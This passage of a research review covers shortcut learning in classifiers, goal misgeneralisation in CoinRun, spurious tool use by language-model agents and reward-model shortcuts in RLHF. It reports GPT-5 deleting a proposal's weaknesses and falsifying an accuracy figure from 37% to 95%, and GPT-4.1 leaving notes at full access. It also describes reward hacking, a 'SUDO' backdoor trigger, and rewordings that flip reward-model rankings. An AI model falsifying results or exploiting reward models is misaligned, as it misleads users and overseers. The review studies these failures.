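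If the models made every prediction with 99% confidence, this pair would have an average D-BAT penalty of 0.02, while the true pair's penalty would be about 3.5 at a mix rate of 0.1. This pair would also distort ACE's estimate of the mix rate, because the loss would stay low even for bounds that are much too high. Held-out loss fails as a guide for D-BAT, which suggests that networks do find unhelpful ways to disagree, although it does not show that they tell the two datasets apart.

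A possible remedy is to penalise differences between the network's internal representations of source and target inputs, which would make it harder for a head to use the camera as a cue. Daniels and colleagues leave this for future work. A strong penalty might do harm, because cows on sand occur only in the target data and the heads need to recognise that combination.

### The choice of network

If the penalty can't single out the intended concept, finding it must depend partly on which features the network tends to learn. Benoit and colleagues ran both methods with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. The table shows six of them, using either ResNet-50 or ViT, a transformer for images. "Supervised" means pretrained with ImageNet's labels, while MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO use its images without labels. The figures are percentages, giving worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds-CC and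 average accuracy for Office-Home, a task with 65 kinds of object.

| Network | Waterbirds-CC: standard | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: standard | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| ViT, MAE | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 |
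| ViT, DINO | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 |
| ViT, supervised | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 |

The best network beat the second best by roughly 10 to 20 points for each method and task. The supervised ResNet-50 was best on Waterbirds-CC, and the supervised ViT was best on Office-Home. ImageNet accuracy predicted this ranking poorly. The ViT pretrained with MAE had the highest ImageNet accuracy but was never the best on these tasks. The one pretrained with DINO came third on ImageNet but failed with DivDis on both tasks.

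Diversification still more than doubled the accuracy of the supervised ResNet-50 on Waterbirds-CC. On Office-Home, however, replacing that network with the supervised ViT raised the accuracy of standard training by 17.6 points. D-BAT then added only 3.3 points, and DivDis reduced accuracy. Office-Home has no single known shortcut that matches the labels completely, so there is a less obvious alternative for the models to learn.

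Benoit and colleagues got a lower DivDis score with ResNet-50 than the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported on Waterbirds-CC. The two figures are not directly comparable because Benoit and colleagues used a different build of the dataset and turned off the random alterations that DivDis normally applies to training pictures.

### When the best network depends on the target data

A developer may not be able to rely on one network for every dataset. Benoit and colleagues built a case in which changing only the unlabelled data changes which of two networks does better. Their intended concept was a division of the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two sets of five, with aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer in one set. As shortcuts, they used two other ways of dividing the pictures, which earlier researchers had found by searching for patterns that networks learn easily. A plain fully connected network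 tends to learn one of these shortcuts, and ResNet-18 tends to learn the other.

The training set contained about 12,000 pictures on which the intended concept and both shortcuts gave the same label. In each of two sets of about 24,000 unlabelled pictures, the intended concept contradicted one shortcut on every picture and matched the other on half of them. The table gives D-BAT's test accuracy in per cent.

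| Shortcut that is always wrong on the target data | Plain network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The plain network's | 89.2 | 56.7 |
| ResNet-18's | 55.4 | 77.0 |

The first model learns whichever shortcut its architecture is biased towards, and D-BAT then trains a second model to disagree with it. This works when that shortcut is always wrong on the target data. For a network that learns a different shortcut, the same pictures have a mix rate of 0.5, which does not suit D-BAT. The mix rate therefore depends on the learned shortcut as well as the data, so a developer cannot always work it out from the pictures alone.

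A ViT and ResNet-18 showed a similar but smaller reversal. The ViT scored 76.4% to ResNet-18's 58.1% on one set of target data, while ResNet-18 led 79.0% to 68.1% on the other. The researchers designed the data to produce this reversal and tested only D-BAT, so the experiment doesn't show how often it happens in practice.

### Adding more hypotheses

Training more hypotheses should in principle give the intended concept more chances to appear. Benoit and colleagues trained extra hypotheses with the second-best network for each method and task, but this did not close the gap to the best network. On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's second model scored 57.1%, and the next three scored about 45%. The best DivDis head scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. On Office-Home, extra models raised D-BAT's best score from 61.9% to 62.6%, while the best DivDis head's score fell from 55.9% to 53.1%.

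DivDis did even worse with 64 heads. The researchers suspect that it fails to reduce its penalty properly with more than about eight heads, because it averages the penalty over all pairs of heads. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so two identical heads hardly affect the average. Penalising only the most similar pair might work better. The researchers did not try as many models with D-BAT, because training each one separately would have taken too much computation.

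More heads did help DivDis on the four-part collages described earlier, where four separate cues each predict the label. Waterbirds-CC has two obvious cues. Extra heads may therefore help when there are more cues to find, but they do not make up for a network that represents the intended cue poorly.

### The case for relying on pretrained features

Some researchers conclude that good features matter more than the method used to diversify or reweight them. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compared networks before and after refitting the last layer with DFR. On ordinary Waterbirds, standard training reached 68.8% accuracy in the worst group and Group DRO reached 90.6%. After refitting, standard training reached 91.1% and Group DRO 90%. No special training method beat standard training by more than one or two points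 after refitting on any of the six datasets, which included satellite pictures and chest X-rays. Group DRO had mostly changed how the last layer used the features and done little to improve the features themselves.

Architecture and pretraining mattered much more. ConvNeXt, a newer pretrained network, reached 97% on Waterbirds with standard training and refitting, well above the DivDis results. However, refitting requires labelled examples from every group.

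Pretrained features are less certain to help when the data look unlike the pretraining images. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested last-layer refitting on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy in the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Diversity without target data

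In a thesis dated September 2026, Yunis objects to relying on either target data or a pretrained network. Target data may be unavailable because a developer may not know where a model will be used, and using a pretrained network does not explain how a network could learn varied features from the start. Yunis therefore looks for ways to diversify models using only the source data.

The first method trains a network, finds the few directions in each weight matrix that have the strongest effect, and blocks them in the next round:

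∇W ← ∇W (I − VVᵀ)

Here ∇W is the gradient for a weight matrix W, I is the identity matrix, and the columns of V are the blocked directions, with usually three added each round. The update removes the part of the gradient along those directions. On the MNIST-CIFAR task, the early networks ignored the photograph. The networks from later rounds relied on it, since swapping cars and trucks made more than 60% of their answers wrong. The later networks' ordinary accuracy was lower because the photographs are harder to classify.

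This did not hold for larger networks. Yunis trained groups of networks on small ImageNet pictures, then fitted a linear classifier to their combined features to recognise the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, another image collection.

| Source of the features | Accuracy on CIFAR-100, per cent |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1 |
| Several networks with different seeds | 29.8 |
| Several networks, earlier directions blocked | 30.4 |
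| Several networks, penalty on similar representations | 35.7 |

Blocking directions gave almost no gain over new seeds. The networks probably learned the same features again in a different arrangement, which satisfies the restriction without adding information. The last row uses a penalty that such rearrangements cannot lower. It compares which pictures two networks treat as alike:

‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

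X and Y are the two networks' internal representations of the same batch, with one row per picture and each column centred on zero. The double bars denote the overall size of a matrix. A value of 1 means that the similarities between pictures are the same in both representations.

None of the penalties helped with language models. Yunis trained groups of six small transformers to predict the next piece of text in simple stories, then tested each group's combined predictions on Simple English Wikipedia. The score is the average cross-entropy loss, so lower is better.

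| Training method | Loss on Simple English Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Different seeds only | 7.68 |
| Penalty on similar representations, five versions | 7.69 to 7.72 |
| Reward for different predictions, three versions | 7.66 to 7.69 |
| More weight where earlier models were wrong, two versions | 7.65 to 7.66 |
| More weight where earlier models were uncertain, two versions | 7.65 |

The differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Giving some models more say in the combined prediction did not help either.

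The penalty on similar representations made the models' internal representations different, but the gradients of the prediction task remained similar across models. Yunis takes the similar gradients as a sign that the models had satisfied the penalty without changing what they predicted. Rewarding different predictions directly avoids this problem, but it rewards new mistakes as much as new correct answers.

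The result covers small models and a difficult test. If the loss is in the usual units, 7.68 corresponds to giving the correct next piece of text a probability of about 1 in 2,200. The experiments also did not use unlabelled target data, so they do not contradict DivDis's gains on MultiNLI. There, a language model has only three answers to choose from, and finding the right cue is at least half of the task. A model that predicts text chooses from thousands of possible answers at every step, so models can disagree in many more ways that have nothing to do with a shortcut.

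## Can an agent find out which goal its reward stood for?

Rewards can be as ambiguous as labels. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent tries out actions, and training adjusts it to earn more reward. If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, the reward does not show which one the designer intended. The agent may then competently pursue the wrong goal in situations where the two goals require different actions. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

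### CoinRun and the moved coin

The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. The level ends when the agent collects the coin, hits an obstacle or has taken 1,000 steps. Obstacles vary from level to level, but the coin is always at the right-hand end. This complete correlation makes the coin's position a shortcut, because "get the coin" and "go right" earn identical reward.

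In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then placed the coin at random. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the researchers also calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than this, so it may have had some influence on them.

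An agent can also fail in a new environment because its skills no longer work there. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous than this, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about a bad outcome. In a small grid world, they tested a way to tell the two failures apart by comparing how well an agent's path fits the pursuit of some goal and how well it fits an arbitrary set of moves. They calculated a probability of over 99.9% that a path leading straight to the goal's old position was goal-directed, compared with about 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost from a new starting point.

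CoinRun's rewards fit the goal "reach the end wall" as well as "get the coin" and "go right". The agents had an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going through it all 114 times it got there. So the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

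In other cases it is less clear what the designer wanted. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards don't show that this was wrong, since the designer could have cared about either colour or shape. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

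### Rare exceptions during training

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues found the shortcut harder to remove in mazes, where an agent trained to find cheese near the upper right corner kept relying on location until the area in which the cheese could appear was quite large.

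Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few exceptions may not be enough. Suppose that finding the cheese earns a reward of 1 and that the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops once the average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible can return this agent. In general, training can produce an agent with the wrong goal when the share of such mazes is no larger than the allowed shortfall in average reward. The theorem shows only that this can happen, so it is compatible with the CoinRun result, where exceptions in 2% of levels worked.

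Their remedy uses *regret*, the gap between the best achievable reward in a level and what the agent earns there:

minimise over agents [ max over levels (best reward − agent's reward) ]

An adversary looks for the levels where the agent's regret is highest. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary moves it away from the corner, and the agent loses the whole reward instead of 1% of it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of the available levels. In their grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than training on random levels, but they did not always prevent goal misgeneralisation.

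Like Group DRO, this method needs training examples that contradict the shortcut, in this case levels where the two goals conflict and the reward is correct.

### Aligned AI's experiment

In 2023 the company Aligned AI tested whether an agent could learn the intended goal without any rewards from levels where the coin had moved. It used ACE, the diversification method whose loss for classifiers appears in an earlier section. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, describe the experiment:

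1. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin on the right, for 200 million time steps.
2. The agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, mainly by moving right. It saved images from the first 50 time steps and received no reward.
3. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded scenes from the original levels. It produced two candidate reward functions that fitted the original rewards. One corresponded to going right and the other to getting the coin.
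4. The agent then either pursued the average of the two rewards or used the answer to one question. For the question, a person would see a high-reward scene for each candidate and pick the right one.
5. With the coin reward selected, the agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using ACE's own estimate as its reward.

The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 other levels. For comparison, they included a simple program that always moved right, choosing at random between running, jumping and moving down.

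| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, coin reward selected | 71.7% |

On more than half of the levels, an agent can get the coin just by moving right, so those levels reveal little about its goal. The simple program left room for a gain of 44.5 percentage points, of which the ACE agent achieved 16.2 and the standard agent 3.6. On one level, both agents jumped over the coin and reached the right-hand wall. The ACE agent then went back for the coin, while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall.

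These are the company's own figures, and no independent reproduction appears to have been published. The paper calls ACE proprietary and does not give its loss. Daniels and colleagues later published a version for classifiers, but not the full procedure for the game. The 2023 paper gives only one score per agent, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent had extra practice on levels with moved coins. Giving another agent the same practice with the "go right" reward would have shown how much the extra practice mattered.

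In a *Fortune* article about the company, Kahn (2023) reported the result as 72%, against 59% for the previous best software. The 59% came from an agent that Armstrong and colleagues had trained themselves, following Langosco and colleagues' design. The two studies' scores are not directly comparable because Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline.

The accounts also differ on how the agent chose between the goals. According to Kahn, ACE tests which hypothesis better explains the new data and repeats this until one fits. In the paper, a person makes the choice, and the researchers leave automatic selection for later work. The paper's version is easier to understand, because the new levels contained no rewards and both goals fit everything the agent saw there. To choose without a person, the agent would need other information about what designers usually want. The paper describes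 asking a person only as a hypothetical and does not report asking outside users.

The scenes shown to the person also have to be mismatched, because a picture of the agent touching a coin at the right-hand end would earn a high reward under both candidates.

### Pursuing several goals at once

An agent that cannot ask can try to satisfy every candidate goal. If getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end are each worth 1 under one candidate and 0 under the other, doing only one averages 0.5, while doing both averages 1. The averaging agent in Aligned AI's experiment got more coins than the standard agent but fewer than the agent with the selected reward. It may have got fewer because a level in the original game ends when the agent collects the coin. To achieve both goals, the agent would have to reach the right-hand end first and then come back, which takes longer and is riskier.

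Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, had already developed a more cautious approach. They treat the reward that a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in the light of the environment the designer had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

The constant β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. If two possible true rewards would lead to the same behaviour in training, they are about equally well supported, even if the designer wrote down only one of them.

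Their example is a robot that has to reach a target, preferably on dirt paths instead of grass. The designer never thought of lava, so the written reward does not cover it. The training environment has no lava, so it gives no evidence about whether crossing lava is harmful, harmless or desirable. Suppose reaching the target adds 10 points and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes four steps and crosses lava once, while the detour takes eight.

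| Route | Lava is harmless | Lava costs 20 | Lava earns 20 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | 6 | −14 | 26 | 6 | −14 |
| Around it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An agent that maximises the average across candidate rewards crosses the lava, because the two extreme possibilities cancel out, while one that maximises the worst case goes around it. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also tests a version that penalises variance, so the agent avoids states whose value differs widely between candidates.

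Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the same idea to a complete correlation, in which two sensors give matching readings for every square in training. On a new map, some squares register as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. A robot that interprets the written reward literally will go to one of these squares. The cautious robot goes to a square that registers as the target on both sensors. It does not need to know which sensor the designer meant, because that square is good under either interpretation.

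When no such option exists and the only route crosses unfamiliar ground, an agent that plans for the worst case may stay where it is. Averaging avoids this problem but depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose an agent has ten hours, and each hour earns three points under goal A or one point under goal B. To maximise the average, it spends all ten hours on A. Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the two rewards as one option. This makes an equal split best, because the logarithm heavily penalises a score near zero on either goal.

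### Concept extrapolation and opposite goals

Armstrong, a co-founder of Aligned AI, sees CoinRun as one case of a broader problem that he called *model splintering* in a 2020 post. It occurs when the concepts used to define a goal don't fit a new situation. *Concept extrapolation* means extending those concepts sensibly to the new situation. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he points out that a concept can be extended in more than one reasonable way. For example, the everyday idea of temperature led both to a physical quantity and to the study of how heat feels.

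The new situation also affects which interpretations are worth considering. In Armstrong's example, the training pictures show either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two possible cues, the top digit and the bottom digit. But a classifier could use any stroke of either digit, so many more rules fit the labels. Unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one make it matter whether a rule uses the top or the bottom digit. Pictures that combine the left half of a zero with the right half of a one would make other differences matter.

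The same applies to CoinRun. Moving the coin separates "get the coin" from "go right", but not "go right" from "reach the wall". Langosco and colleagues had to make the wall permeable to separate those two. An agent that explored only levels with moved coins would have no reason to list all three goals.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that some interpretations cannot be combined. For example, evidence that a person wants a high bank balance may also fit a person who wants a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. Once the blockchain reaches that length, the two goals are exact opposites. Their average is then zero whatever the agent does, so it gives no guidance, and no outcome is good under both goals.

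Armstrong accepted that cautious combination does not work for strictly opposed goals. It works when the goals can be achieved together, as with making paperclips and helping people flourish. But he argued that an agent should ignore a sudden reversal for which there is no evidence. It is no more plausible that a goal suddenly stops mattering than that it suddenly matters twice as much, and averaging the two possibilities gives the original goal.

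Filan asked what would make an agent give these possibilities equal weight. Armstrong pointed to simplicity and to what people say about their own values, since few people would want their values to reverse for such a reason. This is a reasonable reply, but it means the averaging does not solve the problem by itself, because the agent first needs information about people to decide which candidates to include and how to weight them.

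Armstrong also described asking a person as a stopgap for current systems, and said that a harder problem is ensuring that the candidates include the right interpretation. Benoit and colleagues' results for image classifiers support this, since even perfect selection among hypotheses did not help when none had learned the intended concept.

### Tool calls triggered by a cue

Language-model agents can learn shortcuts in the steps they take towards an answer. In September 2026, Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *Spurious Tool Use*, using a seven-billion-parameter model that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for code. In each experiment they added an irrelevant cue to all the factual questions, such as a label that looked like it came from a web index. They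 rewarded the agent only for correct final answers.

The researchers then gave the agent mathematics problems with and without the cue. The table shows how often it searched the web, in per cent, on problems from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and from a second set, GSM8K.

| Cue | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 0.9 |
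| Instruction to put the answer in tags | 23.4 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 1.2 |

A test of final answers could easily miss this. With the web-index label, the search rate on GSM8K rose by 39.2 percentage points, but accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it. An agent can make a pointless search, ignore the result and still earn the full reward. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agent's reward falls when it pursues the wrong goal.

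The effect depended on how closely the cue matched the task in training. Yang and colleagues varied what share of the training questions with the answer-tag instruction were factual. The table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the search rate on mathematics problems.

| Share of cued questions that were factual | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
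| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect was clear at 80% and above and largely absent at 70% and below. This looks like a threshold, but each figure comes from a single training run with one cue, so its exact position is uncertain. The value of 2.1 at 50%, where the cue carries no information about the task, roughly indicates the level of noise.

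A strong correlation between a cue and a tool was not enough to create a shortcut. When the researchers instead added code-related cues to the mathematics problems, Python use on factual questions did not rise comparably. During training, the agent improved from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but made little progress in mathematics. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn to associate a cue with a tool only once it uses that tool well. The cue's meaning also mattered, since code-related cues on factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. If the explanation about tool skill is right, an agent could become more prone to such shortcuts as it becomes more capable, but the evidence comes from one small model trained for 30 steps.

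The researchers largely eliminated the unnecessary searches by having another language model judge whether each tool call was needed. An unnecessary call reduced the agent's reward by half the amount that a correct answer added. The search rate on mathematics problems then fell to 0.3% or less, with or without a cue. The judge supplied information that the original reward lacked, namely that a mathematics problem does not require a web search. These results do not show whether the agent still searched when a factual question required it.

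### Teaching an agent to ask

An agent could avoid some of these mistakes by asking for help during a task. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested this in CoinRun with moved coins. The agent asked an expert for the next action whenever it was unusually uncertain, for example when its confidence in its preferred action was below the 20th percentile of its confidence in training. It did better than an agent without help, even when it asked very rarely. But it often started asking repeatedly only after it had made its mistake. An agent that has learned to go right can be confident as it passes the coin, just as a classifier that has learned to rely on the background can confidently mislabel a cow on sand.

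Agents that operate computers often guess instead of asking. *Just Do It!?* (2025) gives two examples. When GPT-4.1 had to share notes with someone the user barely knew, it left the setting at full access. When GPT-5 had to make sure that a proposal would be accepted, it deleted the section on weaknesses and changed a reported accuracy from 37% to 95%, although it could have improved the wording instead. The instruction did not mention honesty, but few users would have wanted these changes.

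Two studies train agents to ask clarifying questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) rewards an agent for each useful question and for the share of a task's obstacles that it uncovers. After training, agents asked better-targeted and more complete questions on new tasks, and they completed more tasks. The improvement carried over to a different type of task, which suggests that the agents had learned more than when to ask in one setting. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question according to how much the user's reply tells the agent about the correct outcome. An agent that never asks gets no signal from this reward, so the method adds a bonus for asking when a request is ambiguous. Its designers therefore need to know which training requests are ambiguous. This is much easier for requests written for the purpose than for a goal like CoinRun's, whose ambiguity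 appears only when the coin moves.

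## Can disagreement expose shortcuts in the signals used to train language models?

Unlike the reward in CoinRun, the helpfulness of an answer can't be written as a formula. Developers therefore often train a reward model on human judgments to score answers, and then train a language model to write answers that score highly. This is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A reward model can learn shortcuts like any other network, and the language model may then raise its score by exploiting them instead of writing better answers, which is called *reward hacking*.

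### Fitting a reward model to pairs of answers

Each training example consists of a prompt x, an answer that people preferred and an answer that they rejected. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, turns the scores of two answers A and B into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

r is the reward model's score. P is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% with a lead of one point and 88% with a lead of two. Training adjusts r to minimise the average of −log P over the choices people made. This is the same loss as in the logistic regression with an easy and a hard cue, so an easy cue such as length can limit how much the model learns from a harder one such as accuracy.

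The language model then trains to maximise its average score minus λ times its KL divergence from the original model, which stops it from changing too much. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use the exact solution to this problem to study how errors in the score spread:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(r/λ)

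If the reward model overrates one answer by a point, that answer's probability relative to correctly scored answers becomes e^(1/λ) times too high. This factor is 2.7 when λ is 1 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. When λ is small, a slight bias in the reward model can therefore make the language model heavily biased.

Longer, better formatted or more flattering answers can score higher for several reasons. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that a reward model has to compress many qualities into one number, and that traits which are easy to measure survive this compression best. These traits are also easier for a language model to produce than better reasoning. Replacing the human judges with an AI does not remove the problem, because the reward model then learns the AI's blind spots.

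### Length or quality: a small example

Suppose that in every training pair, the preferred answer is correct and 200 words long, while the rejected answer is wrong and 100 words long. The table shows how three scoring rules rank the answers in these pairs and in a pair where the correct answer is the shorter one.

| Scoring rule | Probability that the long, correct answer beats the short, wrong one | Probability that the short, correct answer beats the long, wrong one |
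|---|---|---|
| 2 points for being correct | 88% | 88% |
| 2 points per 100 words | 88% | 12% |
| 1 point for being correct, plus 1 per 100 words | 88% | 50% |

All three rules have the same training loss, 0.127, so we cannot use the training data, or held-out pairs of the same kind, to choose between them. The pair in the last column is a mismatched input, and one human judgment on it would favour either quality or length.

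Training a language model on the mixed rule is dangerous because the rule gives at most one point for correctness but unlimited points for length. A wrong answer of 1,000 words scores 10, while a correct answer of 200 words scores 3. Even a reward model that relies only partly on length can therefore lead a language model to pad its answers.

Real preference data contain some short answers that people preferred, so length does not perfectly predict preference. As with Waterbirds, these examples provide some evidence against the shortcut, but the reward model may still rely on length.

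### Planted phrases and answer length

Researchers can measure how much a model relies on a shortcut by planting one in the training data. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset and 20% of the rejected ones. If they added it to each answer independently, the preferred answer was the one with the phrase in about 94% of the pairs where only one answer had it. In the test data, preferred and rejected answers were equally likely to have the phrase.

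A standard reward model trained on these data picked the preferred answer in 59.2% of test pairs, 11.4 percentage points less than one trained and tested on the original data. With the researchers' method, CausalRM, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. CausalRM divides the network's representation into two parts and computes the score from one of them. A second scorer is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, and the network is trained to prevent this, which moves information about preferences into the part that determines the score.

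The researchers call this a test of sycophancy, but the planted phrase neither flatters the user nor agrees with anything the user said. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn to reward a fixed phrase, but it provides less evidence about whether CausalRM would resist real flattery.

The test of length used the preferred answers to mathematics problems in the data. The standard reward model and two others gave longer answers markedly lower scores, the opposite of the usual bias towards length. CausalRM's average score hardly varied with length. However, the test compared answers to different problems, and the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine how scores compare across prompts. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of the predicted preference probabilities. Some of the apparent length bias could therefore come from differences between the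 problems rather than from the length of the answers.

The same study gives an example of underspecification, in which two reward models performed almost equally well on existing answers but differed once language models were trained to optimise their scores. InfoRM, one of the other reward models, picked the better mathematics answer in 66.1% of test pairs, close to the standard reward model's 67.9%. Yet a language model trained with InfoRM solved only 48.0% of the problems, compared with 67.8% for one trained with the standard reward model. During training, InfoRM's scores and the share of correct answers diverged sharply.

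### Changing the style and keeping the content

A reward model can also be compared with itself. If its score changes greatly when an editor removes headings or filler from an answer, it was probably relying on them. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, build this check into training. Simple rules produce edited versions of each preferred answer that keep its content but neutralise formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases. The rejected answer stays the same. The method then calculates

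sensitivity = average |m − m′| + μ × share of edits that reverse the preference

weight of the pair = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

Here m is the preferred answer's lead before the edit, m′ is its lead afterwards, and μ sets the penalty for a reversal. If removing the headings reduces a lead from 2 to 1.6, the pair's weight falls to 0.6. If the lead instead drops to 0.5, the pair gets the minimum weight of 0.1. Training therefore relies more on pairs whose result does not depend on style.

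The researchers tested this on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard pairs give the worse answer the more attractive style. Guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Hard pairs, standard training | Hard pairs, DynaCF | Easy pairs, standard training | Easy pairs, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.3 | 50.0 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.8 | 54.4 | 90.3 | 90.4 |

The smaller model's score of 41.3% suggests that style often outweighed content. DynaCF raised it to 50.0%, which is still no better than guessing. Even the larger model reached only 54.4%.

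When the researchers calculated the weights only once, before training, accuracy on hard pairs fell to 38.5%, below the result for standard training. The reward model had not yet learned which cues to rely on, so the weights suppressed useful examples. Accuracy rose as the researchers updated the weights more often. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an edit may accidentally remove useful content, and that the method does not check rejected answers. The method is also limited when the correlation between style and quality is complete. If every pair is equally sensitive to style, all the weights fall together and the data still contain no pair in which the better answer looks worse.

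### Preferences that flip

*Preference instability* occurs when a reward model ranks two answers correctly but reverses its ranking after a change that should not matter. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) measured it with three kinds of change. In the first, GPT-4o replaced the words that most affected the scores with near-synonyms, for up to 15 rounds or until the ranking flipped. In the second, the researchers added a warning to the better answer and praise to the worse one, trying up to five combinations. In the third, they inserted the word "SUDO" into the prompt. They tested this only on a reward model that earlier researchers had deliberately trained to reverse its preferences when the word appeared. Inserting the word flipped more than 90% of that model's correct rankings.

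In one example, a reward model correctly ranked 2 August 1776 above 4 July as the date the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. The ranking flipped when researchers added a note to the correct answer that it "may be harmful or misleading" and a note to the wrong answer that it was helpful and safe.

The table shows how rewording and added notes affected three ordinary reward models on pairs from a dataset about harmless answers. All figures are percentages.

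| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly at first | Of these, flipped by rewording | Of these, flipped by added notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9 | 41.0 | 36.0 |
| Skywork, based on Qwen3-4B | 63.8 | 37.8 | 33.1 |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0 | 53.2 | 76.0 |

The procedure searched for wording that would reverse rankings, so the 40% figure does not measure how often ordinary rewording would do so. The weakness is still relevant because RLHF also pushes a language model towards wording that raises its score. The added notes are harder to interpret because a warning that an answer is misleading is a claim about the answer, and a reader who did not know the facts might reasonably take it into account.

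The researchers could often detect reworded pairs from the reward model's internal values. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which re-expresses these values as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A classifier using these features distinguished reworded pairs from ordinary ones with 94.6% accuracy on the Llama-based model, compared with 50.9% for a classifier using the original values. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o. The classifier had evidently learned a kind of shortcut itself, using GPT-4o's style as well as signs of instability.

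### Reward bias substitution

Removing a bias can be risky even after it has been identified. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which suppressing one bias in a reward model leads the language model to exploit another. Length, confidence and flattery tend to be correlated, and each partly indicates quality. A language model that can no longer score higher by writing more may do so by sounding more certain.

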